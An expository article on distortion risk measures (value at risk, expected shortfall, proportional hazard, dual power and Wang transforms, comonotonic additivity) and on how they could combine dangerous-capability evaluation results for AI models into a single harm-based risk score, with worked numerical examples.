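# Combining dangerous-capability evaluation results into one risk score with distortion risk measures

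## What evaluations record and what a risk score summarises

A distortion risk measure turns a probability distribution of losses into a single number, giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Insurers and banks use such measures to set premiums and capital reserves. The same method could in principle turn the results of dangerous-capability tests on an AI model into one score that a developer or regulator can act on. Evaluators would estimate from the results how much harm the model might do across all its uses, then apply the measure to that estimate. Researchers have applied distortion risk measures to the toxicity of language-model output, but using them for dangerous capabilities is still a proposal that no laboratory or regulator appears to have adopted.

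The risk score would be computed from the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone else do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separates these evaluations from tests for misalignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. An obedient model can still be dangerous if its user is malicious. CSIS calls a skill "dangerous" only if it removes or lowers a real obstacle on some plausible route to harm, so the evaluator has to name the harmful outcome, the actor who wants it, and what that actor could already do without the model.

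### What comes out of a test

Evaluators give a model a task, usually with some software tools, let it try several times, and record the results. The simplest record is a success rate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports success rates on a suite of challenges against real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15%, 17% and none. The newer model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the tiers are not an even scale. Irregular also ran a separate set of 22 narrower tasks and reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once. This standard is looser, because a model that succeeds on one try in ten gets the same credit as one that never fails.

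Some evaluators grade partial progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but would have scored zero under pass/fail marking.

A third kind of record is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that models can complete at a given reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

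### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range, as AISI uses the term, is a simulated network of machines and weaknesses that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. Zero Energy imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, unlike the builders of The Last Ones, the builders of Zero Energy did not plant a route for models to find.

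GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, which no later model can exceed, but the newer one took between a third and a half of the time and money.

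None of these figures measures harm. The $168 is what the attack cost the attacker, and there was no victim. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, so the test does not show whether the model could escape detection, keep its access or do real damage. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and for capability that seems right, because a model that did something once can do at least that much. But the results do not set a minimum for harm, which could be close to zero over a year, even with a model this capable, if safeguards work, defenders are alert and few people attempt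 attacks.

A good deal of harm can also occur without frontier capability. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, and that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. The agency pointed to freely available hacking frameworks, cheap open models and illegally resold access. In biology, too, test results and outcomes can differ. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing the work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not settle what current ones can do, but it does show that a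 large effect on written protocols need not carry over to laboratory work.

### Harm as a random quantity

A risk score is computed from a probability distribution of harm, which evaluations do not produce directly. A deployment is the use of a model in one setting, with its own users, tools and safeguards. The harm variable X is the amount of harm a deployment causes over a stated period, such as a year. X is random because nobody knows beforehand who will misuse the model or whether they will succeed. Estimating the distribution of X from capability results requires assumptions about attackers, defences and units of harm. For now, we assume that the distribution is known and that harm is measured in millions of dollars. The table gives three invented deployments, each with three possible outcomes.

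| Harm in the year ($ million) | Probability under X | Probability under Y | Probability under Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Mean harm | 1.09 | 2.13 | 1.09 |

The survival function S(x) = P(X > x) is the probability that harm exceeds x. The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where it is the probability of living past age x. Here S is a step function. It equals 0.10 for 0 ≤ x < 1, because harm exceeds x in both bad outcomes. It falls to 0.01 for 1 ≤ x < 100 and to 0 for x ≥ 100.

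The same step function S also gives the quantiles of X. The quantile at level τ is the smallest x for which S(x) is no greater than 1 − τ, so harm stays at or below it with probability at least τ. The 99% quantile of X is $1 million and the 99.5% quantile is $100 million. Such large jumps between nearby quantiles are common when harm is rare and severe, which is a reason not to rely on any one quantile.

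Some pairs of deployments are easy to rank. Y is at least as likely as X to exceed every level of harm x, with exceedance probabilities of 0.15 and 0.02 at the two steps, compared with 0.10 and 0.01 for X. This means that Y first-order stochastically dominates X. Because the variable measures harm, the dominating deployment is the worse one, whereas with investment returns it would be the better one. Anyone who prefers less harm to more should judge Y at least as bad as X, whatever their attitude to catastrophe, and a score that rated Y as safer would be defective.

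X and Z are harder to rank. Z causes some loss with probability 0.892, compared with 0.10 for X, but its loss exceeds $1 million with probability only 0.002, compared with 0.01 for X. Their survival functions therefore cross, and neither prospect dominates. Their means are also equal. For harm that cannot fall below zero, the mean is the area under the survival function, which in millions of dollars is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.09 for X and 0.892 × 1 + 0.002 × 99 = 1.09 for Z. Yet Z mostly causes small losses, while X usually causes none but is five times as likely to end in the $100 million loss. The mean does not reflect this difference because it treats frequent small losses as interchangeable with rare large ones at a fixed rate.

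The mean is a reasonable summary when the harms are many, small and unrelated, because the yearly total will then be close to its mean and a budget based on it will seldom be far off. An agency that deals with thousands of separate petty frauds can reasonably work this way. This argument is weak when a single outcome is too large to absorb, or when one flaw can set off many of the harms together. Dangerous-capability evaluations exist for those cases.

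### Results over prompts and harm over futures

The distribution of an evaluation's results is easy to confuse with the distribution of X, but they measure different things. Running a model on 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 results, and one can plot their survival function and read off the worst 1%. That curve shows how results vary across prompts, whereas the survival function of X shows how total harm varies across possible futures.

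Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with quantities of both sorts. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one output sampled in reply shows some unwanted behaviour, such as usable instructions for making a toxic gas. Many queries have a small elicitation probability that is not zero, and much of the risk tends to sit with the few highest. That is a distribution over queries. They also define an aggregate risk for a deployment that receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, as the chance that at least one of the n outputs shows the behaviour:

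aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Either the spread over queries or the spread over futures can be zero while the other is not. Suppose users send each query on a list of a million exactly once, and outputs are independent. In one version, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. There is no spread over queries, but the futures differ. About 37% of them contain no bad output, 37% contain one, 18% contain two and 8% contain three or more, so the aggregate risk is about 63%. In a second version with the same average elicitation probability, a single query always elicits the behaviour and the others never do. The spread over queries is then as wide as that average allows, but every future contains exactly one bad output. If users instead picked their million queries at random from the list, with repeats allowed, both versions would give the first pattern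 of futures, so the spread over queries would not affect it.

A risk score should summarise the distribution over possible futures. Within each future, the harms from all the queries sent to a deployed model add up. Only one future will occur, and whoever approves a release doesn't know which. The tail of the distribution over prompts still matters as an input, because an attacker can search for the most effective prompt and reuse it, but a tail measure applied to prompt scores doesn't measure the total harm in the worst futures.

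Aggregate risk describes future outcomes but leaves out their severity. It is the probability that the number of bad outputs exceeds zero, which is one point on a survival function, and it is the same whether a bad output costs $1 million or $100 million.

Most published safety benchmarks stop earlier than that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), covering bias, jailbreaks and other harms as well as dangerous knowledge. Of these, 166 rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Some benchmarks also present the proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues advise against this, because a model that fails on 2% of test prompts does not necessarily have a 2% chance of causing an incident. When they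 combined failure rates with estimates of how often risky requests occur in real use, systems with similar benchmark scores differed by an order of magnitude in implied risk. They also converted failure rates into money, estimating a liability of the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. This is a step towards a harm variable, but the figure is an expected loss, so it would be the same for a platform that lost $10,000 every year and for one that faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $10 million.

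### Many deployments, one number

One model usually has many deployments. Thesis9 describes two for GPT-6.2 Astra: a public version with tight limits on help with hacking, and a more permissive version that OpenAI offers to approved security users under monitoring. The Zero Energy result is the same for both because it concerns the underlying model, but each deployment has its own harm variable. With n deployments, these variables are X₁ to Xₙ. In the simplest case, the harm that the public bears over the year is their sum, which is also random and has its own survival function.

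Developers now base decisions to release, restrict or withhold a model largely on its capability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. The definition does not include an amount of harm, so evaluators can test for the capability before release without guessing how many attackers there will be. But the rating also does not depend on the number of deployments or on whether the developer vets its users. A score based on total harm could reflect both, but it would require a probability distribution that nobody can observe directly.

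The developer or regulator needs a rule that converts the survival function of total harm into one number, which they can compare with a limit fixed in advance. The rule must never rate a dominating prospect as safer than the one it dominates. It must also give X and Z in the table different scores, so it has to specify how much more a rare $100 million loss should count than its share of the mean.

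## Distortion risk measures defined and computed

The mean of X is the area under its survival function, 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 99. A distortion risk measure changes the two probabilities before computing the area. It might replace 0.01 with 0.10, so that the $100 million loss counts for more. The distortion function h makes this replacement. It maps each number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range, never decreases, and satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

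For harm that cannot fall below zero, the distortion risk measure is

ρ(X) = ∫₀^∞ h(S(x)) dx

If h(s) = s, nothing changes and ρ(X) is the mean. Because X takes only three values, the integral for any other h is still the area of two rectangles:

ρ(X) = h(0.10) × 1 + h(0.01) × 99

Every score for X below comes from this line and is in millions of dollars. *Distortion risk measures of sums of two counter-monotonic risks* states explicitly that h does not depend on the distribution of X, a condition that is easy to overlook. An evaluator has to choose h once and apply it to every deployment, because a rule that let h vary with the results could produce almost any ranking.

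### The general formula and the quantile form

Wang and Ziegel (2014), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*, give the version for quantities that can also be negative:

ρ(X) = ∫₀^∞ h(S(x)) dx + ∫₋∞^0 [h(S(x)) − 1] dx

The second integral covers outcomes in which a deployment does net good. Suppose the deployment behind X is also guaranteed to prevent $1 million of fraud, so its outcomes become −1, 0 and 99. With h(s) = √s, the first integral is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 and the second is (0.316 − 1) × 1 = −0.684. The score is 9.2, exactly 1 less than the 10.2 for X with the same h. A guaranteed benefit lowers any distortion score by its full amount. From here on, the harm variable never falls below zero, so the second integral is zero.

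One can also compute the score as a weighted average of quantiles. If q(u) is the quantile of harm at level u, then

ρ(X) = ∫₀¹ q(u) dg(u), where g(u) = 1 − h(1 − u)

When h is smooth, the quantile at level u has weight h′(1 − u), the slope of h at the tail probability 1 − u. The quantile of X is 0 up to level 0.90, 1 from there to 0.99, and 100 above that. The outcome 100 therefore has weight h(0.01), the outcome 1 has weight h(0.10) − h(0.01), and the outcome 0 has the rest. With h(s) = √s, these weights are 0.100, 0.216 and 0.684, and the weighted average is again 10.2. So the score is the mean of X under altered probabilities, with the 1% chance of catastrophe counted as 10%.

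### The common measures

The table applies eight rules to X, to Y, which dominates it, and to Z, which has the same mean.

| Measure | h(s) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | s | 1.09 | 2.13 | 1.09 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 1 if s > 0.05, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ES at 0.95 | s/0.05, capped at 1 | 20.8 | 40.6 | 4.96 |
| ES at 0.99 | s/0.01, capped at 1 | 100 | 100 | 20.8 |
| Worst case | 1 if s > 0, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
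| Proportional hazard, r = 1/2 | √s | 10.2 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Dual power, k = 10 | 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰ | 10.1 | 18.9 | 3.0 |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + 1) | 9.5 | 14.9 | 4.0 |

Value at risk (VaR) at level τ is the quantile of harm at that level. Its distortion function jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 1 − τ. For τ = 0.95, the jump is at s = 0.05, so h(0.10) = 1, h(0.01) = 0 and the score is 1. The score would still be 1 if the $100 million loss became a $100 billion loss.

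At level 0.99, h jumps at 0.01, which is exactly the probability of the large loss, so the VaR of X depends on the value of h at the jump. The score is 1 if h equals 1 only for s > 0.01, and 100 if h also equals 1 at s = 0.01. Wang and Ziegel use the strict inequality for VaR and treat the other version as a separate measure, the right quantile. Wang, Wang and Wei (2020), in *Distortion Riskmetrics on General Spaces*, set out which quantile goes with which version of h. The problem does not arise when h is continuous. The score is also the same whether S(x) is the probability that harm exceeds x or the probability that it is at least x. Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, explain that the two differ only at isolated values of x, which add nothing to an integral.

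Expected shortfall (ES) at level τ is the average harm in the worst 1 − τ share of outcomes, and its distortion function is h(s) = min(s/(1 − τ), 1). At τ = 0.95, h(0.10) = 1 and h(0.01) = 0.2, so the score is 1 + 19.8 = 20.8. Averaging the losses directly gives the same score. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 4% with a loss of 1, which average (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 20.8.

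That calculation uses only four of the nine percentage points of probability at a loss of 1. Averaging all outcomes at or above the VaR instead uses all nine and gives 1.09/0.10 = 10.9, while averaging only the outcomes strictly above the VaR gives 100. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) notes that most definitions of ES agree when losses are continuous but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does here. Wang and colleagues use CVaR as another name for ES, whereas *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) uses it for the average that comes to 10.9.

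ES at 0.99 gives both X and Y a score of 100, although Y is twice as likely to result in the $100 million loss. A safeguard that cut Y's probability of that loss from 2% to 1% would not lower its score. In *A Risk Measure That Goes Beyond Coherence*, Shaun Wang (2001) criticizes both VaR and ES because they ignore much of the loss distribution and so give too little incentive to manage risk.

The worst case is the largest harm with a nonzero probability. It is 100 for all three deployments, and it would still be 100 if the chance of that loss were one in a billion. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) orders these measures by their distortion functions. The worst case has the largest distortion function, and the mean has the smallest concave one (a concave function's slope never increases as s increases). Any concave h therefore gives X a score between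 1.09 and 100. ES at level τ has the smallest concave distortion function that is nowhere below that of VaR at the same level.

The remaining three measures use the whole distribution. The proportional hazard transform is h(s) = s^r, with r between 0 and 1. For a smooth distribution, the hazard rate is the relative rate at which S falls, and raising S to the power r multiplies that rate by r. With r = 1/2, the distorted survival function falls at half the relative rate, which leaves more probability at high levels of harm. X then has the same distribution as the smaller of two independent draws from the distorted distribution. The score is 0.316 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2.

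The dual power transform is h(s) = 1 − (1 − s)^k, with k at least 1. When k is a whole number, the score is the expected largest harm in k independent draws. All k draws are at or below x with probability (1 − S(x))^k, so the largest exceeds x with probability 1 − (1 − S(x))^k. The area under that curve is the mean of the largest draw. For k = 10, h(0.1) = 0.651 and h(0.01) = 0.0956, and the score is 10.1. If the deployment ran for ten independent years with the same distribution of harm, the worst year would cost $10.1 million on average.

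The Wang transform, h(s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + λ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability to a point on the normal scale, moves the point by λ, and converts it back. With λ = 1, the probability 0.01 corresponds to −2.33, which moves to −1.33 and becomes 0.092. Likewise, 0.10 becomes 0.389, and the score is 9.5. Shaun Wang introduced the transform in 2000 in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*. When losses follow a normal distribution, the transform raises their mean by λ standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged.

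Two measures tuned to agree on one deployment can still disagree on others. Proportional hazard and dual power differ by only 0.1 on X, but they give 14.4 and 18.9 on Y, and 5.4 and 3.0 on Z. The dual power transform with k = 10 never multiplies a probability by more than 10. The proportional hazard transform, here a square root, multiplies 0.02 by 7 and 0.002 by 22, so it gives the lower score on Y and the higher score on Z.

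### Dominance

Every distortion risk measure respects first-order stochastic dominance, and the proof takes two lines:

If Y dominates X, then S_Y(x) ≥ S_X(x) at every x, and because h never decreases, h(S_Y(x)) ≥ h(S_X(x)) at every x.

Integrating both sides over x gives ρ(Y) ≥ ρ(X).

The argument requires h to be nondecreasing but not concave or continuous, so it covers VaR as well as ES. Wang and colleagues show that, in a wider class of measures where h may decrease, a measure respects the ordering of losses only if h is nondecreasing. The Gini deviation, a measure of spread with h(s) = s − s², belongs to this wider class. It gives a guaranteed loss of $100 million a score of zero because a guaranteed loss has no spread.

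A score that adds a measure of spread to the mean can still rank a worse loss as less risky. If the score is the mean plus two standard deviations, a certain loss of 100 scores 100, while an even chance of losing 0 or 100 has mean 50 and standard deviation 50, so it scores 150. The gamble scores higher even though it never loses more than 100. For normally distributed losses, this score equals the Wang transform with λ = 2 and cannot produce such a ranking, but harm from rare misuse is far from normally distributed.

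The proof allows ties. VaR at 0.95 gives X and Y the same score, which respects dominance but does not help in choosing between them. VaR at 0.95, the mean and the worst case each give X and Z the same score, while X scores worse than Z in the other five rows of the table.

### Notation in the sources

Papers use several notations for the same measures, and copying a formula from one notation into another can change a score by a factor of a hundred or more.

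Some authors distort the quantile scale instead of the survival function. Tsukahara, in *Estimation of Distortion Risk Measures*, applies a function D to levels u, where D(u) = 1 − h(1 − u), the same as g above. D must be convex to put extra weight on bad outcomes, whereas h must be concave. His proportional hazards distortion, D(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^θ, looks like the dual power formula for h but is the proportional hazard transform with r = θ. Using his formula as h with θ = 1/2 would give X a score of 0.55, about half its mean.

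Papers also differ in how they index ES. Wang and Ziegel use the level, so the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is ES at 0.95. Tsukahara and Acerbi use the tail share, so they write the same quantity as ES at 0.05. Mistaking that 0.05 for a level would mean averaging over the worst 95% of outcomes, which gives 1.15 for X instead of the correct 20.8. Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics*, count quantiles from the largest loss down, so their quantile at 0 is the worst case.

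Acerbi also treats gains as positive, so bad outcomes are in the left tail, and a minus sign in front of the integral makes the risk positive. The weights in his average decrease with the quantile level because the worst outcomes are at the low levels. For harm, the weights have to increase, because the worst outcomes are at the high levels.

The main risk of error with the Wang transform is the sign of λ. Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, applies the transform to the distribution function F for assets and to the survival function S for losses, with the same positive λ, so that both sides of a trade get the same price. Applying the asset version to a loss shifts probability toward smaller losses and gives X a score of 0.05 instead of 9.5. *Distortion risk measures of sums of two counter-monotonic risks* and *New class of distortion risk measures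 and their tail asymptotics* replace λ with Φ⁻¹(p) and call p the level. The Wang transform at level 0.95 therefore has λ = 1.645 and gives X a score of 25.2. Sharing the level 0.95 does not make this score comparable with ES at 0.95.

The exponent of the proportional hazard transform is also written in different ways. Shaun Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, writes it as 1/ρ with ρ at least 1, so more caution means a larger ρ but a smaller r. Any concave h must give X a value of at least its mean, 1.09. Checking for this catches the 0.55 and the 0.05 but not the 1.15.

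### Origins in insurance and the theory of choice

Wang (1996) derives the formula from reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Reinsurers often sell cover in layers. For example, a contract might pay only for the part of a loss between $1 million and $100 million. For X, that contract pays 99 with probability 0.01, so its expected cost is 0.99. A very thin layer from x to x + dx has expected cost S(x) dx, and the mean is the sum of these costs over all layers.

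A reinsurer has to charge more than the expected loss, and Wang considers a price of h(S(x)) dx for each thin layer. A risk that never causes a loss should cost nothing, so h(0) = 0. A certain loss of $1 should cost $1, so h(1) = 1. Of two layers of the same width, the higher one pays out less often and should not cost more, so h must not decrease. Wang also makes h concave so that the price rises relative to the expected loss in higher layers, where losses are rare and large. With h(s) = √s, the bottom layer of X costs 3.2 times its expected loss and the top layer costs 10 times.

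Actuaries at the time mostly based premiums on the mean and variance. Wang objects that losses are often too skewed for the mean and variance to describe, and that such methods generally violate first-order dominance. His formula respects first-order dominance, and the prices it gives the layers of a risk always add up to the price of the whole risk.

Wang and Ziegel point out that insurers use distortion measures to price single risks, while in finance the same measures are used to set the capital an institution must hold. They suggest this is why proportional hazard is common in insurance, while VaR and ES are common in finance. Comparing a score for total harm with a fixed limit is closer to the financial use.

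Economists had reached the same integral earlier, while studying how people choose between gambles. In expected utility theory, the standard account, a person assigns a utility to each amount of money and averages the utilities using the true probabilities. The person dislikes risk because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, changed one axiom of that theory. Suppose someone prefers prospect A to prospect B. Expected utility theory requires that they also prefer a coin toss between A and a third prospect, C, to a coin toss between B and C. Yaari's axiom instead requires that they prefer receiving half of what A pays plus half of what C pays to receiving half of what B pays plus half of what C pays.

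A summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006) states the new axiom in terms of quantiles. If a person prefers A to B, they must also prefer the average of A and C to the average of B and C, where averaging means averaging quantiles level by level. A distortion measure in its quantile form satisfies this axiom because the score of the averaged prospect is half the score of A plus half the score of C, and adding the same half-score of C to both sides of an inequality cannot reverse it. Yaari's theorem also establishes the converse, that anyone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and four more conventional ones ranks prospects by ∫₀¹ f(G(t)) dt, where G(t) is the probability of receiving more than t and f is continuous and nondecreasing. According to Wang and Ziegel, the continuity requirement excludes VaR. They also credit John Quiggin with studying distorted probabilities in utility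 theory in 1982, before Yaari.

Yaari's prospects are gains between 0 and 1, so the formula needs one more step before it applies to losses. Wang supplies it by considering a person with wealth 1 who faces a loss X of at most 1 and therefore holds the prospect 1 − X. Let π be the most this person would pay to be rid of the loss. Paying it leaves 1 − π for certain, which must be as good as keeping the risk:

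1 − π = ∫₀¹ f(1 − S(x)) dx, so π = ∫₀¹ h(S(x)) dx with h(s) = 1 − f(1 − s)

This is the formula for nonnegative harm. A risk-averse person in Yaari's theory has a convex f, which corresponds to a concave h.

Yaari's theory represents risk aversion only through how it transforms probabilities, and it treats the size of losses linearly. Doubling every loss in X therefore doubles the distortion score for any h. A regulator who thinks a $200 million loss is more than twice as bad as a $100 million loss of the same probability cannot express that through h and has to build it into the units of harm.

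## Comonotonicity and the theorem behind the formula

Many rules could turn a survival function into one number. The main argument for the distortion formula is a theorem showing that, for bounded harm, it is the only rule that meets four requirements. Two harms with the same distribution must get the same score, a harm that is at least as large as another in every state of the world must not get a lower score, and adding a fixed amount to a harm must add that amount to its score. The fourth requirement, comonotonic additivity, narrows the choice of rules the most. When harms always rise and fall together, the score of their total must equal the sum of their scores.

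### Three equivalent definitions

Mathematicians call such harms comonotonic, short for "common monotonic" (Deelstra, Dhaene and Vanmaele, 2009, *An overview of comonotonicity and its applications in finance and insurance*). In *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures*, Santos, Righi and Horta (2024) trace the idea to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, who wrote of "similarly ordered functions".

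A state of the world, ω, is a complete account of how the year turns out, and X(ω) and Y(ω) are the harms that two deployments cause in it. X and Y are comonotonic if no two states rank them in opposite orders:

(X(ω) − X(ω′)) × (Y(ω) − Y(ω′)) ≥ 0 for all states ω and ω′

A negative product would mean that one deployment does more harm in ω than in ω′ while the other does less. The condition need not hold for states that together have probability zero.

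Equivalently, two harms are comonotonic if both are nondecreasing functions of a single variable U. We can always choose U to be uniform between 0 and 1 and think of it as the severity of the year. Each harm then equals its own quantile at level U. For deployments X and Y from the earlier tables, this gives the following joint pattern, in millions of dollars.

| Severity U | Probability | X | Y | Total |
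|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| above 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Taken separately, X and Y have the same distributions as before. The table only adds an assumption about which outcomes occur together.

X and Y are also comonotonic exactly when, at every level, the quantile of X + Y is the quantile of X plus the quantile of Y. At level 0.985, for example, the quantiles of X and Y are 1 and 100, and the quantile of X + Y is 101. The quantiles of comonotonic harms add because the total also never falls as U rises, so its quantile at level u is its value when U = u. Conversely, if the quantiles add at every level, the total has the largest variance that the distributions of X and Y allow, and only comonotonic harms reach that variance.

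### Nested failures and correlation

In the simplest case, each deployment either fails or does not. Let A be the set of states in which one deployment fails and B the set in which the other does. The failures are comonotonic exactly when one set contains the other, apart from states of probability zero. If some states belong only to A and others only to B, moving from the first kind to the second removes one failure and introduces the other, which the definition forbids. If A contains B, no state belongs only to B, so this cannot happen. *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures* (Kusuoka, 2001) proves the corresponding fact for graded harm: if X and Y are comonotonic, then for any thresholds a and b, one of the events X ≥ a and Y ≥ b contains the other.

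Suppose two deployments of the same model face the same attacks, and one of them filters the model's output. The filtered deployment fails only if the model gives a dangerous answer and the filter misses it. The unfiltered one fails whenever the model gives a dangerous answer, so it fails every time the filtered one does. If each deployment has its own filter, this usually stops being true, because some attacks get past only the first filter and others only the second. A common shock, such as a flaw in the shared model, can therefore make the deployments much more likely to fail together without making their failures comonotonic.

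Comonotonicity is different from high correlation. If A has probability 0.10 and contains B, which has probability 0.001, the two failures are comonotonic but their correlation is only about 0.09. If A and B instead each have probability 0.10, and each has a 0.001 chance of occurring without the other, their correlation is 0.99 but they are not comonotonic. X and Y in the table above have a correlation of 0.71. A correlation of exactly 1 does imply comonotonicity, because one harm is then an increasing linear function of the other, but Deelstra and colleagues note that the reverse fails. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, attribute many mistakes about correlation to the belief that what holds for normal and similar distributions holds generally, an assumption that fails for rare, severe harm.

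When h is continuous, harms that are almost comonotonic have a total score close to the sum of their separate scores. The pair with correlation 0.99 is not comonotonic, but if each failure costs $1 million and h(s) = √s, its total score differs from the sum of the two scores by less than 0.00001.

### Why distortion scores add

The proof of comonotonic additivity uses the quantile form of the measure, ρ(X) = ∫₀¹ q(u) dg(u). For comonotonic X and Y, the quantile of the total is the sum of the quantiles, so

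ρ(X + Y) = ∫₀¹ [q_X(u) + q_Y(u)] dg(u) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Some distortion functions with jumps need the right quantile instead of the ordinary one. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (Bettels and Weber, 2025) describes how to split any h into one part that uses ordinary quantiles and another that uses right quantiles. Both kinds of quantile add for comonotonic harms, so the proof covers every distortion function, concave or not.

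With h(s) = √s, the comonotonic total in the table scores

√0.15 × 1 + √0.10 × 1 + √0.02 × 99 + √0.01 × 99 = 24.6

which is 10.2 for X plus 14.4 for Y. If X and Y were independent, the total would score 19.1. Its mean would still be 3.22, but the two $100 million losses would coincide in only 0.02% of years instead of 1%.

### From the requirements to the formula

The converse is less obvious, but it also holds. Wang and Ziegel state the theorem that, for bounded harm, a risk measure is a distortion risk measure if and only if it satisfies these four conditions.

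- Law invariance: if X and Y have the same distribution, ρ(X) = ρ(Y).
- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every state, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Constant shift: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every fixed amount c.
- Comonotonic additivity: if X and Y are comonotonic, ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Deployment X is enough to show how the formula appears. Let A be the event that X causes any harm, with probability 0.10, and B the event that it causes the $100 million loss, with probability 0.01. Write 1_A for a harm of 1 that occurs exactly when A does. Then

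X = 1_A + 99 × 1_B

B lies inside A, so the two pieces are comonotonic and their scores add. The second piece is 99 copies of 1_B, which are comonotonic with one another, so its score is 99 times ρ(1_B). By law invariance, the score of 1_A can depend only on the probability of A. Call that score h(0.10), and likewise write h(0.01) for the score of 1_B. The result is

ρ(X) = h(0.10) × 1 + h(0.01) × 99

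This is the same calculation that produced every score for X earlier, although we did not assume an integral to derive it. Monotonicity makes h nondecreasing, because we can always choose a less probable event that is contained in a more probable one. A harm of zero must score zero, so h(0) = 0, and the constant-shift property then gives h(1) = 1.

The pieces of X are the layers that a reinsurer would price separately. For a harm with many possible values, we cut it into thinner and thinner layers. Monotonicity and the constant-shift property bound the approximation error, because changing a harm by at most ε in every state changes its score by at most ε. If the harm is bounded, finitely many layers are enough at each stage. Unbounded harm requires a further continuity condition.

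Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, proved the central step without using probabilities at all. Take any continuous rule I that assigns numbers to bounded functions of the state, and let v(E) be the number it assigns to the function that is 1 on event E and 0 elsewhere. Schmeidler showed that I is comonotonically additive if and only if it can be recovered from v by the integral

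I(X) = ∫₀^∞ v(X ≥ x) dx

for nonnegative X, with a matching term for negative values. This is a Choquet integral, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. When v is monotone and gives the whole set of states weight 1, it is called a capacity. Unlike a probability, a capacity can give two events that exclude each other a joint weight different from the sum of their weights. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, shows how law invariance completes the argument. Events with equal probability must have equal weight, so v(E) = h(P(E)) for some function h.

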